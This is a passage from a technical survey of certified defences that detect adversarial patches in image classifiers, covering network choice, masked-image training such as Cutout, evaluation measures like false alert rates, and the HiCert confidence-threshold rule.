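Li and colleagues kept the same masks but changed the network's training. Their base classifier began as a masked autoencoder (MAE), a kind of transformer that Kaiming He and colleagues introduced in 2021. In the first stage of an MAE's training, which needs no labels, the training program randomly hides most of an image's tiles, typically three quarters. The transformer processes only the visible tiles, and a second, smaller network uses its output to reconstruct the pixels of the hidden ones. In the second stage, developers discard the smaller network and train the transformer to classify complete images.

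This should help a detector for two reasons. First, to reconstruct a hidden tile, the network must learn how the parts of a scene fit together, for example that a dog's head and legs imply a body between them. It may then recognise the dog from whatever parts remain. Second, the network processes incomplete sets of tokens throughout the first stage, so the detector's masked copies resemble the inputs it was trained on, although the detector hides one compact block of tiles and training hides many scattered ones.

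Li and colleagues compared the masked autoencoder with two other transformers of the same size on ImageNet. One was the network from PatchVeto. The other was DeiT, which its developers had trained with stronger data augmentation, meaning random alterations of the training images. None had any further training for the detector. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Certified, 2×2 tokens hidden | 3×3 | 4×4 | 8×8 |
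|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchVeto's transformer | 81.8 | 72.0 | 67.2 | 61.9 | 37.1 |
| DeiT | 81.9 | 75.0 | 71.4 | 67.4 | 48.4 |
| Masked autoencoder | 83.7 | 77.7 | 74.6 | 70.9 | 53.4 |

For 2% patches, which need masks of 3×3 tokens, ViP with the masked autoencoder certifies 74.6% of the images. That is 7.4 points more than PatchVeto certifies and only 9.1 points below the network's clean accuracy.

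However, reconstruction probably accounts for less than half of this gain. DeiT had no reconstruction training, yet it certifies 4.2 points more than PatchVeto's transformer with nearly the same clean accuracy. Li and colleagues credit DeiT's data augmentation, which includes erasing random rectangles and pasting rectangles from one picture into another. Both are similar to masking. The masked autoencoder adds another 3.2 points, but its clean accuracy is also 1.8 points higher, so part of this improvement may come from a better classifier. The evidence for reconstruction is stronger with large masks, since the masked autoencoder's lead over DeiT grows to 5.0 points when 8×8 tokens are hidden.

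Li and colleagues also tried a faster set of masks, each of which hides a full-height band of tokens instead of a square. The band only has to move horizontally, so 2% patches need 12 masked copies instead of 144. For the smallest patches, the time per image fell from 0.92 to 0.11 seconds.

For 2% patches, each band hides 21% of the image, more than four times as much as a square, but certified accuracy fell only from 74.6% to 70.6%. With this network, the 36 masks of 4×4 tokens that move two tokens at a time would certify at least 70.9%, so the bands achieve nearly the same with a third of the copies. The gap between bands and squares widens for larger patches. For 25% patches, the bands certify 46.7% of the images and the squares 53.4%.

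### Separating the network from the detector

PatchCensor and ViP use the same masks and essentially the same rule, so ViP's higher certified accuracy comes from its base classifier. PatchCensor and MR+ differ in both the network and the way they hide the patch, so it is harder to attribute a difference in their results to either one.

In their HiCert report, Zhou and colleagues applied one implementation of the unanimity rule to three networks, using 36 pixel masks each time. They also tested the networks on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The patches were 16 pixels wide in images of 224×224 pixels. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy, in per cent:

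| Base classifier | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked autoencoder | 82.5 / 71.7 | 90.2 / 78.8 | 97.5 / 82.2 |
| Plain vision transformer | 81.7 / 68.9 | 92.3 / 81.7 | 98.8 / 59.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.4 / 61.1 | 88.8 / 62.9 | 97.9 / 42.8 |

On GTSRB, the choice of network changes clean accuracy by at most 1.3 points, but certified accuracy ranges from 42.8% to 82.2%. Both transformers beat the ResNet-50 on every dataset. The masked autoencoder does not always beat the plain transformer, whose certified accuracy is 2.9 points higher on CIFAR-100.

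These results also suggest that attention masking is not the main reason for the transformers' advantage. With 32-pixel patches on ImageNet, the plain transformer certifies 64.9% and the ResNet-50 55.9% when both receive images with 64-pixel squares blanked out. This gap of 9.0 points compares with PatchCensor's 12.4-point lead over MR+ with masks of the same width.

Leaving tokens out may still bring a smaller benefit, especially with large masks. With 64-pixel masks, the masked autoencoder's certified accuracy is 69.3% in Zhou and colleagues' experiment and 70.9% in ViP, a gap about as large as the one in clean accuracy. The gap is wider for 112-pixel patches, which need masks about 130 pixels wide. Zhou and colleagues' figures imply a certified accuracy of about 47% for these patches, compared with 53.4% for ViP, whose masks are almost the same size.

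Even this experiment does not fully isolate the effect of architecture. The ResNet-50 has 25.5 million parameters and the plain transformer has 86.6 million. Zhou and colleagues give 112 million for the masked autoencoder, but that figure probably includes the small network discarded after pretraining, so the two transformers are likely the same size. The three networks also differ in pretraining. Zhou and colleagues then trained the masked autoencoder on each dataset with its original code but used a different procedure for the other two networks, which may explain some of the masked autoencoder's large lead on traffic signs.

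Recent papers use the same kinds of network. Lyu and colleagues tested CertMask with ViT-B/16 and a version of ResNet-50 in November 2025, and Zhou and colleagues used a vision transformer for MRCert, their recovery defence of October 2026.

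## Training classifiers to agree on occluded images

Zhou and colleagues compared three networks and found that networks with almost equal accuracy on complete traffic signs can differ greatly in how many signs they certify. Part of the difference probably comes from training, which ordinarily rewards a network only for labelling complete images correctly, while a certificate depends on the network's predictions for every masked copy of an image.

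### From one copy to all of them

Suppose a detector uses 36 masks and the base classifier labels 99% of the test images correctly under each mask. If the classifier mislabels the same 1% of images under every mask, the detector certifies 99%. If the errors under different masks are independent, the detector certifies 0.99^36, or about 70%. If the classifier never mislabels an image under more than one mask, the errors affect 36 × 1% = 36% of the images, and the detector certifies 64%, the lowest possible figure.

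Average accuracy also does not show how the errors are distributed across the masks. A classifier that makes no errors under 35 masks but misclassifies 36% of the images under the last one still averages 99% accuracy, and it too certifies 64% of the images.

Errors under different masks are usually correlated, but only partly. All the masked copies show most of the same picture, and neighbouring masks overlap, so an ambiguous photograph tends to cause errors under many masks. For example, Huang and colleagues' transformer labelled one mud turtle "mud turtle" in 69 predictions and "terrapin" in 53. But masks in different places hide different things, so other images are misclassified under only one or two masks.

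On ImageNet, PatchCensor's transformer labels 81.8% of complete photographs correctly. To certify a photograph against 32-pixel patches, it must also label 144 masked copies correctly. With equal accuracy on every copy, it would certify fewer than one photograph in a trillion if its errors were independent, and 81.8% if they coincided completely. It certifies 67.2% without any training on masked images.

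### Random squares

The simplest remedy is to hide parts of the training images. Terrance DeVries and Graham Taylor introduced this technique, called Cutout, in 2017 to improve accuracy on ordinary images. Cutout blanks out a square at a random position each time an image is used in training. The image keeps its label, so the network has to learn to recognise the object from what remains.

For PatchCleanser, Xiang and colleagues blanked out two 128×128-pixel squares in each 224×224 training image. Each square has four times the area of the 64-pixel masks that the defence uses against 32-pixel patches. The table shows the percentage of test images that two networks certified for recovery, with and without this training. The patches covered 2% of each ImageNet image and 2.4% of each image in the other collections. SVHN contains small photographs of house numbers, each centred on one digit.

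| Images | ResNet, no Cutout | ResNet, Cutout | Transformer, no Cutout | Transformer, Cutout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.6 | 53.0 | 59.4 | 62.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 39.4 | 78.8 | 77.5 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 18.8 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 69.2 |
| SVHN | 0.9 | 65.3 | 18.4 | 71.7 |

Without Cutout, the ResNet classified 96.6% of the clean house-number images correctly but certified fewer than 1% of them. Cutout did not reduce its clean accuracy on any of these datasets, and on CIFAR-10 it rose from 94.3% to 97.8%. The transformer gained less from Cutout, probably because it already tolerated missing regions better.

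Recovery certification tests pairs of masks, including each mask paired with itself. Any image certified for recovery would therefore also pass the detection check with the same masks, so these percentages are lower bounds for detection. However, training may improve detection less than recovery, because a network without this training handles one mask better than two.

### Marking the hidden pixels

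McCoyd and colleagues had already trained the networks for Minority Reports on images with one randomly placed square hidden. They also gave each network an extra input, a grid with a 1 for each visible pixel and a 0 for each hidden one. The grid lets the network distinguish a grey mask from a grey object.

They also replaced the network's ordinary filters with sparsity-invariant convolutions, which Jonas Uhrig and colleagues had designed in 2017 for images with missing pixels. An ordinary filter computes a weighted sum of all the pixels in its window, so the grey fill affects the result like any other colour. A sparsity-invariant filter leaves out the hidden pixels and scales up the weighted sum of the rest to compensate. If a mask hides three of the nine pixels in a window, the filter multiplies the weighted sum of the other six by 9/6.

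The certificate remains valid with the extra input. The grid of 1s and 0s depends only on where the detector puts the mask, so it is the same for the clean and the patched image.

Training on partly hidden images had almost no effect on accuracy on complete ones. On CIFAR-10, the networks were 92.5% accurate with or without it. Accuracy fell from 94.1% to 93.8% on Fashion-MNIST and rose from 99.58% to 99.63% on MNIST, differences no larger than the variation between training runs.

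When McCoyd and colleagues left out this training, they found the defence "extremely ineffective", but they give no figure. Huang and colleagues later measured the effect of similar training on MR+, their ResNet-50 version of Minority Reports. Hiding random squares in the training images raised the share of CIFAR-10 images that MR+ certified from 68.5% to 86.8% for 2% patches, and from 18.5% to 65.6% for 25% patches. MR+ uses different networks and mask positions from Minority Reports, so the effect on the original defence may have been different.

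### Training on the worst masks

If a random square covers only background, as it may, the network learns little from it. Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches*, noticed that networks trained with Cutout still misclassified some masked images in which the object was easy to recognise. They therefore trained on the masks that the network handled worst.

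They measured how much a pair of masks disrupted the network by the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the network's confidence in the true label. A confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a confidence of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3. For patches covering 3% of the image, PatchCleanser can use 36 masks of 69×69 pixels. Finding the pair with the highest loss then means trying 666 combinations for every training image, and the search has to be repeated each time the image is used because the network has changed since the last search.

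Greedy Cutout finds an approximate answer with 26 runs of the network:

1. Try nine larger masks of 100×100 pixels, one at a time, and keep the one with the highest loss.
2. Try the four 69-pixel masks that together cover this larger mask exactly, and keep the worst of them.
3. Leave that small mask on the image and repeat the first two steps to find a second mask.

The network then trains on two versions of the image, one with two large masks and one with two small ones.

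Saha and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the training masks. These are the percentages of images that a ResNet certified for recovery, with 36 masks and patches of 2.4%:

| Masks used in training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutout | 77.8 | 52.6 | 55.5 |
| Random choice from the defence's own masks | 77.1 | 51.6 | 56.7 |
| Masks over the region that most influences the label | 79.6 | 55.0 | 55.8 |
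| Greedy Cutout | 84.3 | 61.0 | 67.5 |
| Worst pair, by exhaustive search | 85.1 | 62.5 | 69.3 |

Training with the defence's own masks made little difference by itself, but choosing the most harmful masks helped considerably. Choosing masks that covered the most influential region was much less effective. Saha and colleagues suggest that a mask also disturbs the network by adding long edges, so the most harmful mask is not always the one over the most influential region.

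On ImageNet, Greedy Cutout raised the transformer's certified accuracy from 58.1% to 62.3% for 3% patches, but lowered its clean accuracy from 83.1% to 82.0%. For 1% patches, the method hardly seems worthwhile, because certified accuracy rose by only 0.4 percentage points and clean accuracy fell by 1.4. The gain may be smaller because training used the masks for 3% patches.

All these results concern recovery. For detection, the search would be simpler because only single masks matter. Trying all 36 masks takes 36 runs and is certain to find the worst one, while the first two steps of Greedy Cutout take 13 runs and should usually find one nearly as bad. Training on single masks would also hide less of each image, which might reduce the loss of clean accuracy.

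### Results for detection

Huang and colleagues measured directly how much training on partly hidden images helps a detector. They tested PatchCensor and MR+ with and without fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing network, in this case with random regions hidden. For 2% patches, the certified accuracies in per cent were:

| Images | PatchCensor, before | PatchCensor, after | MR+, before | MR+, after |
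|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 40.9 | 70.3 | 22.0 | 48.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.1 | 92.8 | 68.5 | 86.8 |
| ImageNet | 67.2 | 69.4 | 56.0 | 56.3 |
| Food-101 | 72.3 | 67.6 | 60.4 | 64.8 |

PatchCensor gained little on datasets other than traffic signs, and on Food-101 it lost 4.7 points. The transformer's clean accuracy on Food-101 also fell, from 86.5% to 83.4%, so the fine-tuning seems to have made it a worse classifier overall. Huang and colleagues used the same settings for both networks and suspect they did not suit the transformer.

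MR+ gained little on ImageNet for a similar reason. The network became more consistent under masks but less accurate overall, and the two effects nearly cancelled out. Clean accuracy fell from 80.6% to 75.5%, while the share of correct labels that came with a certificate rose from about 69% to 75%.

Fine-tuning helped more when the masks were large. For 25% patches, it raised PatchCensor's certified accuracy from 37.1% to 45.6% on ImageNet, from 36.6% to 42.3% on Food-101, and from 6.7% to 28.3% on traffic signs. A defender who expects only small patches can probably use a pretrained transformer without this fine-tuning for everyday photographs, but not for traffic signs.

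Even for traffic signs, the benefit depends on how the classifier is trained. In a separate experiment with 2% patches, Huang and colleagues obtained 83.7% on GTSRB with a fine-tuned transformer, 13 points more than in the table.

### Why traffic signs are hard

Fully visible traffic signs are easy to classify, but the predictions are hard to certify because the sign fills most of the image and central masks can hide the digits of a speed limit. Ordinary training does not require the network to recognize partly covered digits, because the whole digit is always visible.

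Saxena and colleagues sampled 2,000 test images, 651 of which showed speed limits. Their normally trained convolutional network certified none of those 651 for recovery.

Mask-aware training applies two of the defence's own 36 masks to every training image. The training program picks the first mask at random from all 36. It picks the second from the 16 masks in the interior of the grid half of the time and from all 36 otherwise, so the second mask lies in the interior 72% of the time, compared with 44% for a purely random choice.

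With patches of 2.4%, certified accuracy for recovery rose from 1.7% to 53.5% for a small convolutional network and from 4.8% to 60.0% for a ResNet-50. The ResNet's accuracy on complete images without the defence fell from 99.2% to 97.9%. The recovery check includes every mask applied alone, so a detector using the same masks and the trained ResNet would certify at least 60.0% of the signs. The untrained ResNet would also certify more signs for detection than for recovery, so training would not necessarily raise certified detection by the same 55 points.

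The comparison also does not show that mask-aware training is better than Cutout. Normal training included no images with hidden regions, and Cutout alone had raised Xiang and colleagues' ResNet from 0.9% to 65.3% on house numbers. In Saha and colleagues' experiments, training with masks chosen at random from the defence's own set did no better than Cutout. Favouring central masks may make a difference on traffic signs, but Saxena and colleagues did not test this separately, and they trained each network only once.

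The overall figure of 60.0% is also weak evidence about speed limits, because the other signs make up 67% of the sample and could account for all of it. Mask-aware training removed the small network's peak of errors under the central masks, which is some evidence that the network did learn to read partly covered digits.

### What training cannot fix

Suppose two signs, such as speed limits of 30 and 80, differ only in one digit, and a mask covers that digit completely. The two masked copies are then identical, so any classifier must give them the same label. At least one of the signs therefore cannot get a certificate, and more training can only change which one.

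A better detector could avoid this only if the digit is larger than the patch. If the digit fits within the patch bound, the attacker can paint an 8 over the 3 and produce an exact copy of the other sign, so no detector can certify the first sign and also accept the second without an alert. If the digit is larger than the patch but smaller than the mask, the mask size causes the problem, and a defender can solve it by using more and smaller masks.

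Small objects cause the same difficulty in photographs, and Xiang and colleagues show ImageNet examples in which a 32×32 square hides the object entirely. Training on such images teaches the network to predict the label from the surroundings, for example "aeroplane" from sky alone. These predictions can receive valid certificates on test images with typical backgrounds, but the network becomes less reliable when an object appears somewhere unusual. Greedy Cutout may increase this risk, since the mask with the highest loss is probably often the one that hides the object.

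If a photograph labelled "dog" also contains a cat, a mask over the dog leaves only the cat visible. The classifier then reasonably predicts "cat", but the detector treats this as a disagreement and raises a false alert. Training the classifier to predict "dog" here would teach it to ignore the visible cat. A classifier that can assign several labels to an image, like those PatchDEMUX protects, suits such scenes better.

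Some classes are also too similar, or overlap too much, for a classifier to separate them consistently. Xiang and colleagues' transformer certified every test image of hamsters and African hunting dogs for recovery, but only 4% of those labelled "Appenzeller" or "screen". The Appenzeller is a Swiss mountain dog, and ImageNet has separate classes for three similar Swiss breeds. ImageNet also has separate classes for screens, monitors and desktop computers, and one photograph may show all three.

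Training can also make a classifier's predictions agree on the wrong label. A classifier that labels every image "stop" is perfectly consistent but certifies only stop signs. The training methods described here reward the correct label rather than agreement itself, but a network that is less sensitive to masks may also repeat its mistakes more consistently. After training, the classifier might label every masked copy of the mud turtle image "mud turtle", or it might label them all "terrapin".

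Huang and colleagues' results show a slight effect of this kind. After fine-tuning, the share of clean traffic signs on which all predictions agreed on a wrong label rose from 0.4% to 0.9% for PatchCensor and from 0.02% to 1.1% for MR+. On ImageNet, PatchCensor's share was much higher but rose only from 6.3% to 6.5%.

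## Measuring clean accuracy, certified accuracy and false alerts

Most papers on these detectors report only clean accuracy and certified accuracy. Neither figure shows how often the detector gives a wrong answer without an alert, or directly shows how often it raises an alert on a correctly labelled, unattacked image. Zhou and colleagues define measures for both in their HiCert report.

### Six measures

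In the formulas below, # means "number of images", f(x) is the base classifier's label for a clean test image x, and y is the true label.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | #(f(x) = y) / #(all images) |
| Certified accuracy | #(f(x) = y and certified) / #(all images) |
| Certified ratio | #(certified) / #(all images) |
| False alert rate | #(f(x) = y and alert) / #(f(x) = y) |
| False silent rate | #(f(x) ≠ y and silent) / #(f(x) ≠ y) |
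| Silent accuracy | #(f(x) = y and silent) / #(silent) |

Clean accuracy here is the accuracy of the base classifier, whether or not the detector raises an alert. Unlike certified accuracy, the certified ratio includes certificates for misclassified images. The false alert rate is the proportion of correctly classified images on which the detector raises an alert. The false silent rate is the proportion of misclassified images on which it raises none. Silent accuracy is the proportion of predictions without an alert that are correct.

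All six describe clean images. A "false silent" image is therefore an ordinary classifier mistake that the detector did not flag, not a missed attack. Zhou and colleagues caution that the number of alerts on clean images does not measure how well a detector catches patched ones.

### The unanimity rule on ImageNet

Zhou and colleagues applied the unanimity rule to the 50,000 ImageNet test images, with a masked autoencoder as the base classifier and 36 masks for 32×32-pixel patches. The images divide as follows:

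| | Silent | Alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 69.3% | 13.2% | 82.5% |
| Wrong label | 6.6% | 10.9% | 17.5% |
| Total | 75.9% | 24.1% | 100% |

Every image in the top left cell has a certificate, and no other image does. All six measures follow from the table:

- Clean accuracy is 69.3 + 13.2 = 82.5%.
- Certified accuracy is 69.3%, and so is the certified ratio, because no misclassified image has a certificate.
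- The false alert rate is 13.2 / 82.5 = 16.0%.
- The false silent rate is 6.6 / 17.5 = 37.7%. The report gives 37.9%, presumably from unrounded counts.
- Silent accuracy is 69.3 / 75.9 = 91.3%.

The detector raises an alert on 24.1% of clean images, while the false alert rate is 16.0%. The first figure is higher because the detector also raises alerts on most of the images that the classifier gets wrong. About 45% of all its alerts on clean images accompany a wrong label, so the alerts are useful even without an attack. A user who accepts only answers without an alert sees 8.7% wrong labels instead of 17.5%, but gets no answer for almost a quarter of the images.

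The certified ratio depends on which images count as harmful. It is 69.3% if the detector must catch every wrong label. If the same detector only has to catch changed labels, CERTIFY also accepts the 6.6% of images on which all the predictions agree on a wrong label, so the certified ratio rises to 75.9% while certified accuracy stays at 69.3%.

A clean image can be classified correctly or not, trigger an alert or not, and be certified or not, which makes eight combinations. Zhou and colleagues list the share of images in each, and four are empty here. One of the empty combinations is a misclassified, certified image that triggers no alert. No valid detector can produce this combination, because a certificate guarantees an alert on every misclassified patched version of an image, and a clean image counts as one of its own patched versions, since an attacker may fill the patch with the original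 pixels. Zhou and colleagues instead explain the zero by saying that misclassified images with strong support for the true label are extremely hard to find.

An image can be misclassified and certified and still raise an alert, but none did in this experiment. The unanimity rule makes the other two empty groups impossible: correctly classified images with both an alert and a certificate, and correctly classified images with neither.

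### Why the gap consists of false alerts

When the base classifier labels a clean image correctly, so that f(x) = y, the image has a certificate exactly when it triggers no alert. This is because CERTIFY issues a certificate exactly when every masked copy gets the label y, and DETECT raises no alert exactly when every masked copy gets the label f(x), which here equals y.

The correctly labelled images without a certificate are therefore the ones that cause false alerts:

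clean accuracy − certified accuracy = share of images with a correct label and an alert

Dividing by clean accuracy gives

false alert rate = 1 − certified accuracy / clean accuracy

With these formulas, a reader can work out the false alert rate under the unanimity rule from the two accuracies that papers usually print. The last column of this table is calculated in that way, and all figures are in per cent:

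| Images and base classifier | Largest patch | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | False alert rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ViP's masked autoencoder | 2% | 83.7 | 74.6 | 10.9 |
| ImageNet, PatchCensor's transformer | 2% | 81.8 | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| ImageNet, PatchCensor's transformer | 25% | 81.8 | 37.1 | 54.6 |
| GTSRB, HiCert report's masked autoencoder | 2% | 97.5 | 74.3 | 23.8 |
| GTSRB, PatchCensor's transformer | 2% | 97.4 | 40.9 | 58.0 |
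| GTSRB, PatchCensor's transformer | 25% | 97.4 | 6.7 | 93.1 |

PatchCensor's transformer was not trained on masked images in any of these rows. The detector built on it raises an alert on more than half of the traffic signs that the transformer labels correctly, and on almost all of them when it uses masks for the largest patches.

Under the unanimity rule, training that raises certified accuracy without changing clean accuracy removes one false alert for every certificate it adds, so a defender can gain certificates without causing more false alerts.

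The identity does not hold for rules that use confidence thresholds. PatchGuard++ raises no alert on some correctly labelled images that it cannot certify, and HiCert certifies some images on which it raises an alert.

### Two meanings of clean accuracy

Papers differ in how they count a correct label that comes with an alert. McCoyd and colleagues count it as an error, as do Xiang and Mittal.

Huang et al. and Li et al. report the base classifier's accuracy and ignore alerts. Huang et al. note in a footnote that this differs from earlier work on certified detection, and say they chose this measure to show how pretraining affects the base model.

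In the ImageNet example, clean accuracy is 82.5% if alerts are ignored and 69.3% if they count as errors. This choice also changes what the gap between clean and certified accuracy measures. If alerts are ignored, the gap under the unanimity rule is the share of images with false alerts. If alerts count as errors, the gap is the share of images that the detector classifies correctly without an alert but does not certify, and an attack on those images might go unnoticed. Under the unanimity rule, this gap is always zero.

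When alerts count as errors, a small gap between clean and certified accuracy can hide a large loss of clean accuracy. Minority Reports with its low threshold certifies almost every image that counts towards its clean accuracy, but false alerts have already lowered that accuracy well below the network's own.

Comparison tables that mix the two conventions are misleading. For 2% patches on ImageNet, Li and colleagues list accuracies of 83.7% for ViP, 61.6% for PatchGuard++ and 58.5% for ScaleCert. Alerts count as errors in the last two figures but not in ViP's, so ViP appears to lead ScaleCert by 25 points. When alerts count as errors for both, ViP's clean accuracy is about 74.6% and its lead is 16 points. When only the networks are compared, ScaleCert's pruned ResNet-50 is about 75% accurate and ViP's lead is about 9 points.

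On CIFAR-10, the detector with the higher clean accuracy depends on whether alerts count as errors. Huang and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 98.7% for PatchCensor and 92.4% for Minority Reports with its high threshold. PatchCensor certifies 84.1% of the images, so if alerts count as errors, its clean accuracy is also 84.1%, about 8 points below Minority Reports. PatchCensor still certifies far more images than Minority Reports, which certifies only 43.8% at that threshold. A user who cares most about uninterrupted service might still prefer Minority Reports, but the published table doesn't make that clear.

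### The PatchCensor figures and their correction

Zhou and colleagues noticed that the main tables in the journal version of *PatchCensor* report different measures under the same names. They write that Huang and colleagues corrected this in an updated version. In the comparison that Zhou and colleagues took from the update, PatchGuard++ has a clean accuracy of 62.9% at all four thresholds, as it should if the figure describes the network alone. The comparison gives no clean accuracy for ScaleCert.

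The update also did not resolve a conflict between two certified accuracies for the fine-tuned PatchCensor on GTSRB with 2% patches. One of the main tables gives 83.7%, and a more detailed table later in the paper gives 70.3%.

A mix-up between measures cannot explain this difference. In the detailed table, the detector raises no alert on only 71.2% of the signs, and none of the other measures for 2% patches equals 83.7%. Sampling error is also too small to explain it, at about 0.4 points for 12,630 test images. The tables also differ on the transformer's own accuracy (99.9% and 97.1%) and on the certified accuracy of MR+ (54.7% and 48.4%). They most likely come from separate training runs, although Huang and colleagues do not say so.

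Zhou and colleagues used the lower figure for PatchCensor but the higher one for MR+. PatchCensor's lead over MR+ on traffic signs is therefore 29 points in the main table, 22 in the detailed table and 16 in the HiCert report. The 16-point lead should be disregarded because it compares figures from two different tables.

Two other rows of the main tables combine results from before and after fine-tuning. PatchCensor's ImageNet entry lists 81.8% clean accuracy and 69.4% certified accuracy. According to the detailed tables, the original transformer has 81.8% clean and 67.2% certified accuracy, while the fine-tuned one has 82.7% clean and 69.4% certified accuracy.

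For CIFAR-10, the entries give PatchCensor's result before fine-tuning (84.1%) and MR+'s result after fine-tuning (83.3%), so the two detectors seem about equally good. In the detailed results, PatchCensor reaches 88.3% and MR+ 83.3% when both networks are fine-tuned, and 84.1% and 54.9% when neither is. The error made PatchCensor, the paper's own method, look worse than it was.

### Detectors that score well and are useless

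A detector that raises an alert on every input certifies every image. Zhou and colleagues note that HiCert turns into this detector when its threshold is 1. The opposite extreme is a detector that never raises an alert and certifies nothing. With the masked autoencoder on ImageNet, the two compare with the unanimity rule as follows, in per cent:

| Measure | Always alerts | Never alerts | Unanimity rule |
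|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, ignoring alerts | 82.5 | 82.5 | 82.5 |
| Clean accuracy, alerts as errors | 0 | 82.5 | 69.3 |
| Certified accuracy | 82.5 | 0 | 69.3 |
| Certified ratio | 100 | 0 | 69.3 |
| False alert rate | 100 | 0 | 16.0 |
| False silent rate | 0 | 100 | 37.9 |
| Silent accuracy | undefined | 82.5 | 91.3 |

The detector that always raises an alert would look perfect in a paper that reported only the base classifier's accuracy and certified accuracy, because both would be 82.5%. Reporting the false alert rate would reveal the problem. McCoyd and colleagues count an image towards certified accuracy only if the detector also raises no alert on the clean version, so this detector's certified accuracy would be zero under their definition.

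This kind of inflation arises only with rules that can certify a correctly labelled image and also raise an alert on it, which the unanimity rule cannot do.

Silent accuracy has a similar weakness. A detector that stays silent on only the ten easiest images out of 50,000 would probably reach 100%, so the figure should be reported with the share of images on which the detector is silent. Huang and colleagues report both, as "accuracy in the trust domain" and "ratio of verifiable inputs". Under the unanimity rule, the product of the two is certified accuracy. For PatchCensor on ImageNet, this is 73.5% × 91.4% = 67.2%.

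### A camera that rarely sees a patch

The chance that an alert is due to an attack also depends on how common attacks are. Suppose a camera takes 10,000 pictures, of which one contains a harmful patch and the other 9,999 resemble the ImageNet test images. The unanimity rule raises an alert on 24.1% of the clean pictures, or about 2,410. Even if it also catches the patched picture, only one alert in 2,411 (0.04%) is due to an attack. Of the false alerts, about 1,090 are on pictures that the classifier mislabels without any attack, and 1,320 are on pictures it labels correctly. At one picture per second, the user would get an alert about every four seconds.

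In general, if π is the share of pictures with a harmful patch, d the share of those that trigger an alert, and a the share of clean pictures that do, then

share of alerts due to a patch = πd / (πd + (1 − π)a)

When π is 1 in 10,000, the detector can raise an alert on at most one clean picture in 10,000 if half of its alerts are to be genuine. No detector described here has a false alert rate close to that while certifying most images. Even on the easier CIFAR-10 pictures, the fine-tuned PatchCensor raises an alert on 6.9% of clean images when it guards against 2% patches, so about one alert in 690 would be genuine.

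The person or system that handles the alerts therefore has to treat them as routine. A driver who must take over every few seconds will soon ignore the warning. A more realistic response would be to run a slower second classifier or take a new photograph from another angle.

Zhou and colleagues suggest taking several pictures of an object in quick succession, because they found that very similar images can differ in whether they trigger an alert. Accepting a label as soon as one picture passes without an alert will reduce interruptions. But the attacker then needs only one picture to pass with the wrong label, so the guarantee requires a certificate for every picture in the series.

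The 10,000 pictures also include about 7,590 clean ones without an alert, and 660 of these have the wrong label. Attacks add very little to this number. If the attacker picks a picture at random, the chance that it lacks a certificate is at most 30.7%, so the probability that a picture without an alert contains a harmful patch falls from 1 in 10,000 to at most about 1 in 25,000. If the attacker can find a vulnerable picture and evade the detector every time, the probability rises slightly, to 1 in 7,591, because the alerts have removed only clean pictures. Ordinary mistakes are still 660 times as common, but an attacker can choose the sign and perhaps the wrong label, so a single attack may do more harm than a typical mistake.

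### Which figures to report together

For the unanimity rule, a reader can reconstruct the four-way table from the base classifier's accuracy, the certified accuracy, and the share of clean images with a wrong label and no alert. Papers often leave out the third figure. For rules with confidence thresholds, a reader needs the shares of all eight combinations, or at least the two accuracies, the false alert rate, the false silent rate and the certified ratio.

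Clean accuracy, certified accuracy and the false alert rate should all come from the same network at the same threshold. In their comparison table for PatchGuard++, Xiang and Mittal bold two results for Minority Reports on CIFAR-10, a clean accuracy of 92.4% and a certified accuracy of 77.6%. Each is the best in its column, but the two were measured at different thresholds.

Repeating the training also helps show how much results vary between runs. McCoyd and colleagues ran four trials on CIFAR-10, and certified accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.1 percentage points, depending on the threshold. A one-point lead in a single run is therefore weak evidence that one detector is better than another. If the conflicting traffic-sign figures for PatchCensor come from separate runs, the variation can be more than ten times as large.

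## Confidence thresholds that certify images with disagreeing copies

Under the unanimity rule, one wrong label among the masked copies of a clean image removes its certificate. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, the classifier labels a full image of a 50 km/h sign from GTSRB correctly but labels some of the masked copies "100 km/h". They also show a patched version of the sign that gets the same wrong label in full and in every masked copy, so the unanimity rule raises no alert.

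The detector HiCert, from December 2025, certifies many images with disagreeing masked copies by also checking the classifier's confidence, which is often low when the classifier mislabels a copy. An attacker cannot change the confidence on the copy that hides the patch, so the detector can still use low confidence there as evidence.

### The rule and its proof

HiCert has one threshold, τ:

```
DETECT(z)
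  a = f(z)
  for every mask M:
      b, c = label and confidence of f on z with M hidden
      if b ≠ a or c < τ:  return ALERT
  return a

CERTIFY(x, y)
  for every mask M:
      b, c = label and confidence of f on x with M hidden
      if b ≠ y and c ≥ τ:  return "no certificate"
  return "certified"
```

DETECT raises an alert unless every copy's prediction matches the full image's prediction and has a confidence of at least τ. CERTIFY allows misclassified copies as long as their confidence is below τ, and it does not check the confidence of correctly classified copies.

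The proof that a certified image is safe starts with any harmful patched version x' and a mask M that hides the patch. Applying M to the clean image and to x' produces identical copies, so both have the same label b and confidence c.

1. If b is the true label, the full patched image has a different label, because x' is harmful. The copy under M disagrees with it, and DETECT raises an alert. This is the old proof for the unanimity rule.
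2. If b is a wrong label, the certificate guarantees that c is below τ. DETECT therefore raises an alert whether or not the full patched image also has the label b.

The proof only requires identical copies to get identical confidence values, so it holds even if the confidence is a poor estimate. Any other score computed from the masked copy alone would also work. The choice of score determines how many images get a certificate and how many alerts are raised as a result. When Zhou and colleagues reversed the inequality in CERTIFY, so that wrong copies had to be confident, they needed a small τ to certify most images with disagreeing copies. The matching alert rule would also have to be triggered by confident copies, which most clean images have.

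At τ = 0 no confidence is below the threshold, so HiCert is the unanimity rule. At τ = 1 every confidence is below it, so HiCert always raises an alert. Thresholds up to 1/k, where k is the number of labels, have the same effect as τ = 0, because the k confidences add up to 1 and the highest is at least 1/k. With two labels, HiCert stays the unanimity rule until τ exceeds 0.5.

### An example with nine copies

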